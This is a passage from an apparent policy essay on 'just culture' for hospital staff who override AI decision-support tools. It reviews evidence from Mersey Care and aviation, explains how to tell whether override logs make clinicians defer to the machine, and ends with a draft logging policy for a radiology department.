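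Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, compared the trust's records before and after the change. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two divisions fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017, and requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. Kaur and colleagues estimated the financial benefit at about £2.5 million.

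Suspensions fell partly because the trust had decided to suspend fewer people. The fall shows that managers carried out that decision, which matters to the staff they would otherwise have suspended, but it does not show that anyone became more honest. The growth in reports is more relevant to honesty. However, the period measured starts before the programme did, and Kaur and colleagues assumed that the true number of incidents stayed about the same.

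The financial estimate is weaker still. After adjusting for inflation and acquisitions, Kaur and colleagues found that salary costs averaged £157 million a year before the change and £148 million after it. They called this a saving of about £4 million a year, but the averages are already yearly, so the difference is about £9 million a year. Most of that difference comes from 2016–17, when salary costs fell from £157 million to £143 million. They then rose to £154 million. Total operating costs, with a one-off charge spread out, averaged £216 million before and £217 million after, so the trust as a whole did not spend less.

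The researchers added £1 million in lower legal and termination costs to the £4 million, and credited half of the total, £2.5 million, to the programme. They had no comparable trust to measure against, so nothing supports choosing one half rather than one tenth, which would have given £0.5 million.

The study was also not independent. Two of its five authors, Joe Rafferty and Amanda Oates, introduce themselves in *Transforming organisational culture principles and practice of restorative just culture* as Mersey Care's chief executive and workforce director. A third, Sidney Dekker, is the leading advocate of the restorative approach. The interviewees were executives, including the chief executive and workforce director, managers and a staff representative, but no front-line staff. NHS England (2021) described the trust as working with Dekker on a study to highlight the economic case for just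 culture, which is a different aim from testing whether that case exists.

Northumbria University's *Restorative Just Culture CPD course launch* later made larger claims, crediting the trust with 85 per cent fewer disciplinary investigations and 95 per cent fewer suspensions while its workforce grew by 135 per cent. The university and the trust run courses on the method together, so both have an interest in its success.

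### A review of 44 newer studies

In their review *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues (2026) found 44 quantitative studies published between January 2021 and July 2026 on how organisations treat health workers after an incident. Staff in supportive, non-punitive organisations generally reported less distress, recovered better and suffered fewer effects on their careers.

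Forty of the studies measured distress or recovery. Only one measured disclosure, five measured other safety-related outcomes, and none followed staff over time to see whether the organisation's response changed how often they reported incidents or spoke up. Most studies asked people about their feelings and their employer at the same time. Distressed people may judge their employer more harshly, so the link between the two could run in either direction. Kyriakeli and colleagues could not search three of the databases they had planned to use, so they may have missed some studies.

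The review gives hospitals good reason to treat staff kindly after a bad override, but little basis for predicting whether this will make them more willing to override the automation again.

### When reports increase

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them staff report. Suppose a hospital has 400 incidents one year and staff report a quarter of them, giving 100 reports. The next year it receives 150. Staff may have become more trusting and reported 37.5 per cent of 400 incidents, or they may have reported a quarter of 600.

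Feeling safe to report and actually reporting do not always go together, so surveys cannot fully show whether a review scheme works. *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* compares one department's answers with published results from Sweden, Germany and the United States. The Swiss department scored relatively well on non-punitive response to error, but its score for reporting errors was among the lowest, and two thirds of its respondents had reported nothing in six months. The US hospitals had the lowest score for non-punitive response and the highest for reporting. The comparison lacks a statistical test and mixes one department with whole hospitals, but it suggests that neither measure should be used as a substitute for the other.

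Staff can also feel encouraged to report errors without trusting how their organisation will respond. In the 2024 survey of staff in England's National Health Service, 86 per cent said that their organisation encouraged them to report errors, according to Patient Safety Learning, a campaigning charity. Yet two fifths were not confident that it would treat them fairly if they were involved in one.

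A separate count of incidents makes it possible to estimate what share of them staff report. Airlines can use flight recorder data to work out what share of recorded deviations the pilots also reported. A hospital can have reviewers read a random sample of care records. If they find 40 incidents and staff reported 10 of them, the reporting rate is about 25 per cent, whatever the total number of reports. Incidents that nobody wrote down will be missing from both the reports and the care records.

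The kinds of reports staff file can also help explain a rise in reporting. Staff can conceal a near miss more easily than a serious injury, so growing trust should mainly increase reports of near misses. If injuries account for most of the growth, patients may be coming to more harm.

### When overrides fall

A log captures every override, so a drop in the count means staff really are making fewer overrides. The machine may have improved, or staff may have become afraid to contradict it, and a log that stores only overrides can look the same in both cases.

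Suppose a hospital's machine gives 1,000 recommendations and is wrong in 100. Before logging begins, staff override it 120 times and are right 70 times. After logging begins, they override it 50 times and are right 40 times. The table compares this hospital with a second one that started with the same figures, where the supplier improved the machine so that it was wrong only 50 times. All the figures are invented.

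| | Before logging | After: staff are afraid | After: the machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Overrides | 120 | 50 | 50 |
| Justified overrides | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong overrides | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Missed machine errors | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Total mistakes by staff | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 58% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of machine errors caught | 70% | 40% | 80% |

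At the first hospital, missed machine errors doubled from 30 to 60 after logging began, while wrong overrides fell from 50 to 10. If missing a machine error does three times as much harm as a wrong override, weighted harm rose from 50 + 3 × 30 = 140 to 10 + 3 × 60 = 190. A manager could still present the change as a success, because staff make 10 fewer mistakes overall, agree with the machine more often, and are right in 80 per cent of their overrides instead of 58.

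The verdict depends on that weight. If a missed machine error does w times the harm of a wrong override, logging makes things worse when

10 + 60w > 50 + 30w,

or when w is greater than 4/3. Where wrong overrides are the more harmful mistake, the same change in behaviour would be an improvement. The hospital therefore has to estimate the two harms before it can say whether fewer overrides are good news.

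Fear would also produce the rise from 58 to 80 per cent, because it mainly deters people from overrides they are unsure about. If the success rate rises while the number of overrides falls, that is a reason to investigate.

Reviewers can distinguish the two hospitals by checking a random sample of agreements. If they checked 100 of the 950 agreements at each hospital, they would expect to find about six missed errors at the hospital where staff are afraid and about one at the other.

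Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The most demanding form of oversight in their framework requires people to intervene when the AI is wrong and to trust it when it is working well. By that standard, the number of overrides and their success rate are not enough to show that oversight is effective. The framework is a proposal, and the researchers have not yet shown that organisations using it do better.

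### Test cases with known machine errors

A hospital can plant machine errors and measure the share that staff catch. For example, it could show radiologists a wrong AI result alongside an old scan whose diagnosis was confirmed by later tests. If staff catch 70 per cent of the planted errors before logging begins and 40 per cent afterwards, something has made them defer more to the machine.

With 40 test cases in each period, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, if the cases are independent. Detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent would take about 350 cases in each period, more than a small department could manage.

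The test cases have to enter the log in the same way as ordinary work. If staff do them in a training session that no manager will see, they have nothing to fear, and the test will miss the effect it is meant to detect. Mixing the cases into the normal worklist solves this, but someone must remove each case before it affects a patient. The hospital should agree the method with staff representatives first, since people who discover a secret test may trust the log even less.

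The test set should also include correct advice, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would score 100 per cent. Even a well-designed set covers only the errors its designers thought of, and people who know that tests exist may become more suspicious of the machine than usual.

### Judgments recorded before the advice

If the log includes staff's first answers, the hospital can find out where extra missed errors come from. Suppose that in 75 of the 100 cases where the machine was wrong, staff first gave the right answer. They abandoned it 5 times before logging and 35 times after. In the other 25 cases, they were wrong from the start in both periods. The whole increase in missed errors, from 30 to 60, comes from people who had the right answer and abandoned it.

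That pattern would suggest that staff had become less willing to disagree, but not necessarily out of fear. They could also have come to trust the machine more after a run of good results.

This method does not work for alarms that interrupt people before they have formed a view. The nurse who closed the sepsis alert, for example, had no earlier answer to record. The method can also change what it measures, because people may take less care over an answer they expect the machine to check.

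### Staggered introduction

If a hospital starts logging in every ward on the same day, it cannot separate the effect of the log from that of a new software version or a busy winter. It can instead introduce the log in a few wards at a time, in random order. If the share of machine errors caught falls from 70 to 50 per cent in wards with the log, and from 70 to 65 per cent in wards that don't have it yet, the log probably accounts for about 15 points of the 20-point fall.

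Measuring whether the review scheme works requires a baseline from before logging began. Many hospital computers already store records of overrides that nobody reads, just as Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions before players could challenge calls. The hospital can use totals from those old records for each department as the baseline and promise not to look up individuals.

The hospital can also stagger the protection. Every ward would start with a basic promise not to discipline staff, and wards would then get a stronger measure, such as a gatekeeper from outside the department, in random order. If staff catch more machine errors soon after their ward gets the gatekeeper, and there is no similar rise in the wards still waiting, the hospital has evidence that the added protection works. The airlines' results lack this comparison.

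Staff who move between wards will carry their expectations with them, which makes the difference between wards with and without the log look smaller than it is. One well-known dismissal could frighten staff on both kinds of ward. A hospital with six wards has very few units to compare, and staff may not come to trust the promise not to punish them before the trial ends.

### Anonymous surveys

Only staff know whether they followed advice they thought was wrong. Hospitals can ask them directly in a survey: "In the past month, did concern about how an override might look lead you to accept a recommendation you disagreed with?" This is more useful than asking whether the hospital encourages independent judgment, because many NHS staff are encouraged but do not expect to be treated fairly.

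Most general safety surveys cannot directly measure fairness and trust, according to Logroño, Al-Lenjawi and colleagues (2023) in *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture*. They surveyed 212 nurses at a hospital in Qatar using the Just Culture Assessment Tool, a questionnaire designed to measure both. A hospital could add its own question about overrides to such a questionnaire.

The people who fear the log most may be the least willing to answer a survey about it. If 52 per cent of staff reply, as in AHRQ's survey, and 30 per cent of those admit to following advice they thought wrong, the true share of staff could be anywhere from 16 per cent, if none of the others did so, to 64 per cent, if all did. In a department of twelve radiologists, even an anonymous answer may reveal who gave it. Surveys also miss people who are so used to agreeing with the automation that they no longer notice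 when they disagree.

### Disciplinary cases that cite the log

A hospital can count how often managers use the log as evidence in a disciplinary case and how often they ask for a named entry. Even a single case may breach the agreement, so both staff representatives and management should see the counts.

A count of zero disciplinary actions does not show that people feel safe. The pilots at US Airways left the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) although their union admitted that the company had disciplined no one over a report. Managers may learn about an override from the log and discipline someone for it but cite another reason, or punish them with worse shifts, which disciplinary files don't record. The count will also be zero if staff have stopped overriding the machine.

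The count and a yearly survey take little enough work to start at once, but the hospital needs to plan the test cases and staggered introduction before the log goes live. Before then, it should also publish the result that would make it change its rules, such as a 10-point fall in the share of machine errors caught. If it waits for the figures, a manager who favours the machine can pick the success rate of overrides as the measure and call the scheme a success.

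## Fitting the rules to advice from AI

A hospital that wants its rules in place before the log goes live could copy most of them from an airline. But some of the airlines' rules don't work for an AI tool that reads scans or suggests treatments, because they were written for a few automatic warnings and for recordings of how an aircraft flew.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

A pilot must normally obey a resolution advisory, so a reviewer can start by assuming that the pilot should have responded. Most AI advice is optional, so a radiologist who rejects it has broken no rule. A reviewer who demands a justification is treating the advice as an order.

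Federico Franchina, a professor of transport law, described this problem for air traffic controllers in a 2023 issue of EUROCONTROL's magazine. He considers a case where an AI system suggests the correct action, the controller does something else and an incident follows. He asks whether she had a duty to follow the suggestion, whether a court could use it as evidence, and whether the AI was working to the same standard as she was. If she followed wrong advice, he asks whether she accurately understood how the AI would behave. An employer should answer these questions before an incident, because afterwards the AI's correct suggestion will look like the standard the controller should have met.

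*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a position paper from the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), proposes that the AI should always offer a pilot several options, with its confidence in each, rather than a single fixed outcome. This would partly avoid the problem, but the log would need a different definition of an override, since a pilot who picks the second option on the list has hardly disagreed with the AI.

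### Thousands of recommendations

IATA reported about one RA above 10,000 feet for every 5,600 flights. At that rate, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year would receive one roughly every 11 years. RAs at lower altitudes would shorten that gap, but she would still receive very few. A radiologist who reads 20 scans a day with an AI tool, 220 days a year, receives 4,400 pieces of advice a year. If he rejects 5 per cent, he overrides the tool 220 times a year.

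An airline can therefore discuss every RA with the crew, but it learns little about any one pilot's habits. With twelve such radiologists, the hospital would need 660 hours a year to discuss every override for 15 minutes, but it can calculate each radiologist's override rate to within about 0.6 of a percentage point. For AI advice, controlling who may calculate a named person's override rate matters at least as much as hiding the name on a single event.

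### Answers that arrive late or never

An RA recording contains most of what a reviewer needs to decide whether the pilot complied. An AI log often lacks the information needed to judge an override, and the override itself may be the reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same difficulty in research on courts, where it is called the *selective label problem*. Researchers can find out whether a released defendant commits a crime but cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

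Suppose a tool flags 100 suspicious spots on lung scans. Radiologists accept 80 of the warnings and order biopsies, so the hospital soon learns which of those spots were cancer. They reject the other 20 and order nothing. A year later, 4 of those 20 patients return with symptoms, and 2 have cancer. The share of wrong overrides could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, because nobody knows whether the other 16 patients have cancer. Half of the returning patients had it, but that rate can't be applied to all 20, since those 4 came back only because they were ill.

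A bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, suggests a partial solution. Courts had randomly assigned cases to judges who differed in leniency, so the researchers could use defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released.

A hospital that assigns scans at random could do the same. Suppose two radiologists each receive 100 warnings. One orders 90 biopsies, which find 21 cancers, and the other orders 70, which find 20. If the first would order a biopsy whenever the second would, the 20 extra biopsies found one extra cancer, so about one in 20 of the second radiologist's additional overrides was wrong. The method needs far more cases than this to be reliable, and it can't assess warnings that both radiologists would reject.

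### A tool that changes between versions

In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, from the same magazine issue, the air traffic controllers Baumgartner and Malakis (2023) point out that AI systems can change their behaviour as they learn from new data, while conventional automation is more static. Even a tool that changes only when its supplier installs an update can surprise staff.

Suppose 60 per cent of a tool's warnings about old calcium deposits are false, and a radiologist learns to reject them. An update then cuts the share to 20 per cent. If nobody tells her, she will keep rejecting them, and most of her overrides will now be wrong. Just culture should still protect her, because all her experience is with the old version. The hospital should have told her about the change.

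*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a rule for US government agencies that hospitals could adapt. Each AI system would have a dossier recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect amended the rule the system applied would require a new legal procedure. A hospital would not need anything so formal, but it could define a *material update* as one that changes the tool's error rate by more than a stated amount. After each material update, it would tell staff what had changed and restart its statistics.

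### Other people who want the log

A justified override shows a supplier where its tool failed and what an expert would have done instead, which makes it valuable training data. Patients may benefit from the improved tool, and a complete ban on sharing could deny them that benefit. But radiologists who agreed to a safety review did not agree to help develop a product.

ECA and IFALPA make this argument about flight data. They say that pilots consent to monitoring on condition that the data are used only for safety and do not leave the programme without further consent. They want professionals to consent collectively before anyone uses such data for AI, and to share collectively in any commercial benefit. Elsewhere, their paper rules out commercial use by manufacturers altogether. The two positions are hard to reconcile, but neither would let a supplier take the data without consent.

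Fear of the log would also make its data unreliable. In the earlier example, the frightened hospital staff followed the machine in 60 cases where it was wrong. A supplier that treated every agreement as confirmation that the machine was right would train its next version to repeat those 60 errors.

An employer may also want the log in order to reduce the time spent on overrides. Suppose a radiologist spends four minutes on a scan when she agrees with the AI and nine when she disagrees, because she looks again and writes an explanation. Ten overrides a day then add 50 minutes to the department's work. A manager could discourage overrides by setting a target for scans per hour, without learning any names or disciplining anyone. The target works like the fixed burden in the threshold calculation, and it would remain even if the employer promised not to punish overrides.

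### What aviation specialists expect

Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, describes a double bind that he expects to have a chilling effect. A pilot can face blame for ignoring the AI if she uses her own judgment and has an accident, and for following it if its advice was unsafe. Kirwan expects professionals who worry about this to avoid using the AI, or to agree with it whenever a case is unclear. He also expects them to be less frank in their reports, since a pilot's admission that she thought the AI might be right but trusted her own experience could be used against her in court.

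The prediction comes from three specialists in safety culture, who went through the 48 items in EUROCONTROL's staff questionnaire and judged how an intelligent assistant might change the answers. They rated just culture and reporting among the three areas where the effect would be greatest, for better or worse. Kirwan calls the results speculative, because the panel was small and aviation did not yet have assistants of the kind he had in mind.

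His proposals also show how hard it is to limit a log's use. He suggests that an assistant could act as a "living black box" and reconstruct an incident, including the reasoning behind each decision. He also says that managers must make sure assistants do not inform on staff. Such a detailed record could meet both aims only if managers could not see it.

Specialists disagree about whether just culture has to change. Franchina would keep the principle and adapt liability law instead. The usual tests of intent and causation would still apply when a person supervises the AI or can see how it works, but would be more flexible when the AI acts alone or its reasoning is hidden. Baumgartner and Malakis think just culture may need a new definition. They note that controllers receive no formal training in machine learning, so an employer will find it hard to blame them for decisions that involve it.

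That argument works just as well under the existing definition, which already makes people's training the standard for judging them. The definition also applies equally to following bad advice and rejecting it. Employers mainly need more specific rules about who may use a log and what counts as adequate training for each tool.

Aviation workers do not think the person at the end of the chain should take the blame for a machine's failure. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports a survey by EASA of 231 professionals with some connection to AI. One question described a control centre where a digital controller keeps aircraft apart and a human planner coordinates traffic in and out of the area. The digital controller fails, and two aircraft come too close. Respondents chose who should be accountable:

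| Who should be accountable | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The organisation providing air traffic control | 39% |
| The authority that approved or oversaw the system | 27% |
| The manufacturer | 15% |
| The designer | 13% |
| The human planner | 6% |

Of 231 respondents, 227 wanted accountability for such systems to be regulated. One respondent who was unwilling to work alongside an AI feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

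The survey closed in January 2024, and EASA reached its volunteer respondents partly through its own AI community. The question also stated that the machine had failed and did not mention whether the planner had followed or rejected advice. The answers therefore show little about how colleagues would judge an override that went wrong.

ECA and IFALPA also warn that if responsibility is unclear, people may act to shift liability instead of acting to get the best outcome. As unions, they have an interest in limiting their members' liability, but the warning is consistent with the threshold calculation.

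### The case for monitoring individuals

Complete protection for individuals would also protect some people whose work puts patients at risk. One radiologist may accept every AI finding without looking at the scan. Another may override the AI often because he reads scans badly, and a third may dismiss its warnings more readily for some groups of patients than for others. The hospital can't help or stop these radiologists if it can't tell which log entries came from the same person.

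Some scholars of public administration want agencies to monitor such patterns. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that agencies should have to collect information on how their staff use algorithms, for instance by tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that declaring that a person supervises an AI does not prove that she does. It recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct the AI, why, and how long they spend on each case. It also warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign, so someone must also read individual cases.

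Evidence from the courts supports the concern about discrimination. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Stevenson and Doleac found that race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. These departures were associated with longer sentences for black offenders, which may reflect bias.

An individual's pattern of overrides can also reveal skill. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial, and found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked. For example, they were less likely to release people facing violent charges, while weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The sample is small, but it suggests that a hospital that could identify its best overriders could learn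 from them.

The override rate alone would not identify them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their decisions led to about as many errors as the decisions of judges who did not see it. A 30 per cent override rate is therefore consistent with no overall gain or loss.

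### Monitoring without an open file on everyone

A hospital can look for discrimination without naming anyone, because it could detect the problem in a department's total long before it could in any one nurse's figures. Suppose a nurse closes sepsis alerts for 40 per cent of her 50 black patients and 30 per cent of her 150 white patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Across 20 nurses with 1,000 black and 3,000 white patients in total, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

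Even then, the nurses may not be at fault. If the tool raises more false alarms for black patients, nurses should close more of those patients' alerts. The hospital has to compare wrong overrides and missed machine errors in each group, so it again needs to review agreements as well as overrides.

Finding a radiologist who accepts all the AI's advice does require figures for each person, but they should count mistakes rather than disagreements. Suppose the department adds 20 test cases with known AI errors to each radiologist's work every year, and a typical radiologist catches 70 per cent of the errors. The gatekeeper could look more closely at anyone who catches 8 or fewer. A typical radiologist has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of scoring that low by chance, and in a department of twelve typical radiologists there is a 6 per cent chance that at least one will. A radiologist who catches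 only 40 per cent of such errors would score 8 or fewer in about 60 per cent of years.

A low score can still be bad luck, so peers should review the person's work before anyone releases a name. Two radiologists from another hospital could read a sample of the person's ordinary cases, including some where the person agreed with the AI and some where they overrode it, without knowing whose cases they were. These reviewers would understand the work and have less reason than close colleagues to protect the person. The hospital would need to name the person only if the reviewers found a continuing danger to patients that training had not removed.

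Reviewing agreements as closely as overrides keeps the personal penalties for each in balance. But the hospital should not publish how often each person agrees, because staff may then start rejecting good advice, as the freelancers in Almog's study did.

Judges and other public officials have a weaker claim to secrecy than hospital staff, because they exercise public power over people who cannot choose another decision-maker. A court might reasonably publish figures that a hospital should keep with a gatekeeper. Patients also have a strong interest in having dangerous radiologists identified, but the hospital can do that through peer review without publishing a ranking.

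### A draft policy for an imaging tool

The following policy is for the department of twelve radiologists who use an AI tool to look for bleeding on head scans. "Tested" means that airlines or hospitals have worked under a similar rule, not that anyone has measured how the rule affects overrides.

| Clause | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority | The tool advises and the radiologist decides. She needs nobody's permission to override it. | Tested in hospitals, where doctors can override prescribing alerts |
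| 2. Record | The hospital logs agreements and overrides, with the tool's version and what it displayed. | Tested in aviation, where recorders capture ordinary flights |
| 3. Purpose | The hospital uses the log to improve care and the tool. It does not use it for appraisals, pay, rotas or speed targets. | Limits on discipline tested in aviation; ban on speed targets untested |
| 4. Names | Only a gatekeeper, whom the radiologists elect from another department, can link an entry to a person. The gatekeeper destroys the link once the case has a confirmed answer, or after two years. | Gatekeeper tested in aviation; election and two-year limit untested |
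| 5. Selection | Reviewers read every override and a random tenth of agreements. | Untested |
| 6. Hearing | If the record does not explain a decision, the gatekeeper asks the radiologist. Reviewers judge the decision before they learn what happened to the patient. | Conversation tested in aviation; hiding the outcome untested |
| 7. Protection | The hospital does not discipline anyone for an honest error or a reasonable decision, whether she followed the tool or overrode it. Recklessness, impairment and falsified records are exceptions. | Tested in both for reported events; untested for AI logs |
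| 8. Patterns | A low score on test cases leads to anonymous review by outside peers, then training. The hospital learns the name only if the peers find a continuing danger. | Release of names for a continuing danger tested in aviation; test-case limit untested |
| 9. Fairness | Each year, reviewers compare both kinds of mistake across groups of patients. | Untested |
| 10. Updates | The hospital explains each material update before radiologists use it. Reviewers judge a decision by the version in use at the time. | Untested |
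| 11. Supplier | The supplier receives no override data unless the radiologists consent collectively, and never receives their names. | Consent rule tested in aviation, according to ECA and IFALPA; untested for AI logs |
| 12. Reporting back | The gatekeeper tells each radiologist what a review of her case found. Every three months, the hospital tells all staff what the log revealed about the tool and what it has done in response. | Sharing trends tested in aviation; individual answers about AI untested |
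| 13. Ending | If the policy ends, it still protects data collected under it. | Part of US aviation rules |
| 14. Limits | This policy binds only the hospital. Courts, prosecutors and licensing boards may still obtain the care record. | A warning to staff, with nothing to test |

Clause 7 protects both agreement and disagreement with the AI's advice, as California's vetoed bill would have done. Clause 4 would need to be reviewed if Congress passed the Right to Override Act, because the act's ban on sharing named override data might prevent the gatekeeper's calls.

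The workload is manageable for this tool. In the three months covered by the earlier figures, the department read 3,600 scans with the AI and overrode it 166 times. Reviewers would read those 166 cases and 343 agreements. At five minutes per case, plus 20 conversations of 15 minutes each, the work would take about 47 hours, or less than four hours a week. For a tool that gives 2,000 recommendations a day, the hospital would have to replace clause 5 with a rule requiring a much smaller sample of both agreements and overrides.

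### What the overrides revealed

Clause 12 gives radiologists a reason to cooperate. A radiologist who overrides the tool spends her own time and takes a personal risk, while the benefit goes mainly to future patients and the supplier. If she never hears what came of her override, the log will seem to exist only to monitor her.

A useful notice would be specific. For example, the hospital might report that reviewers confirmed 40 justified overrides in the past three months, and that in 22 of them the tool had flagged old calcium as fresh blood. The hospital would also say that it had told the supplier and when to expect a correction. It would include the tool's errors that staff missed, such as five small unflagged bleeds near the base of the skull, so that radiologists would know where to look more carefully. Airlines learned about their faulty terrain warnings in much the same way.

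Some hospitals already collect part of the information. Duke Health, a US hospital group, has an AI flag in its safety reporting system. A flag like this lets a hospital find reports about AI without searching every description for a tool's name. But reporting is voluntary, so a report exists only if someone notices a problem and files it. Flagged reports can therefore add to the hospital's random sample but not replace it.

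Individual answers may also improve people's judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review laboratory studies in which ordinary people predicted whether offenders would reoffend. People did fairly well in a study where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in studies where they did not. This compares different experiments, and a radiologist may wait months for a confirmed answer. But without any answers, she cannot learn whether the warnings she rejects are usually false, so she has to keep guessing when she overrides them.
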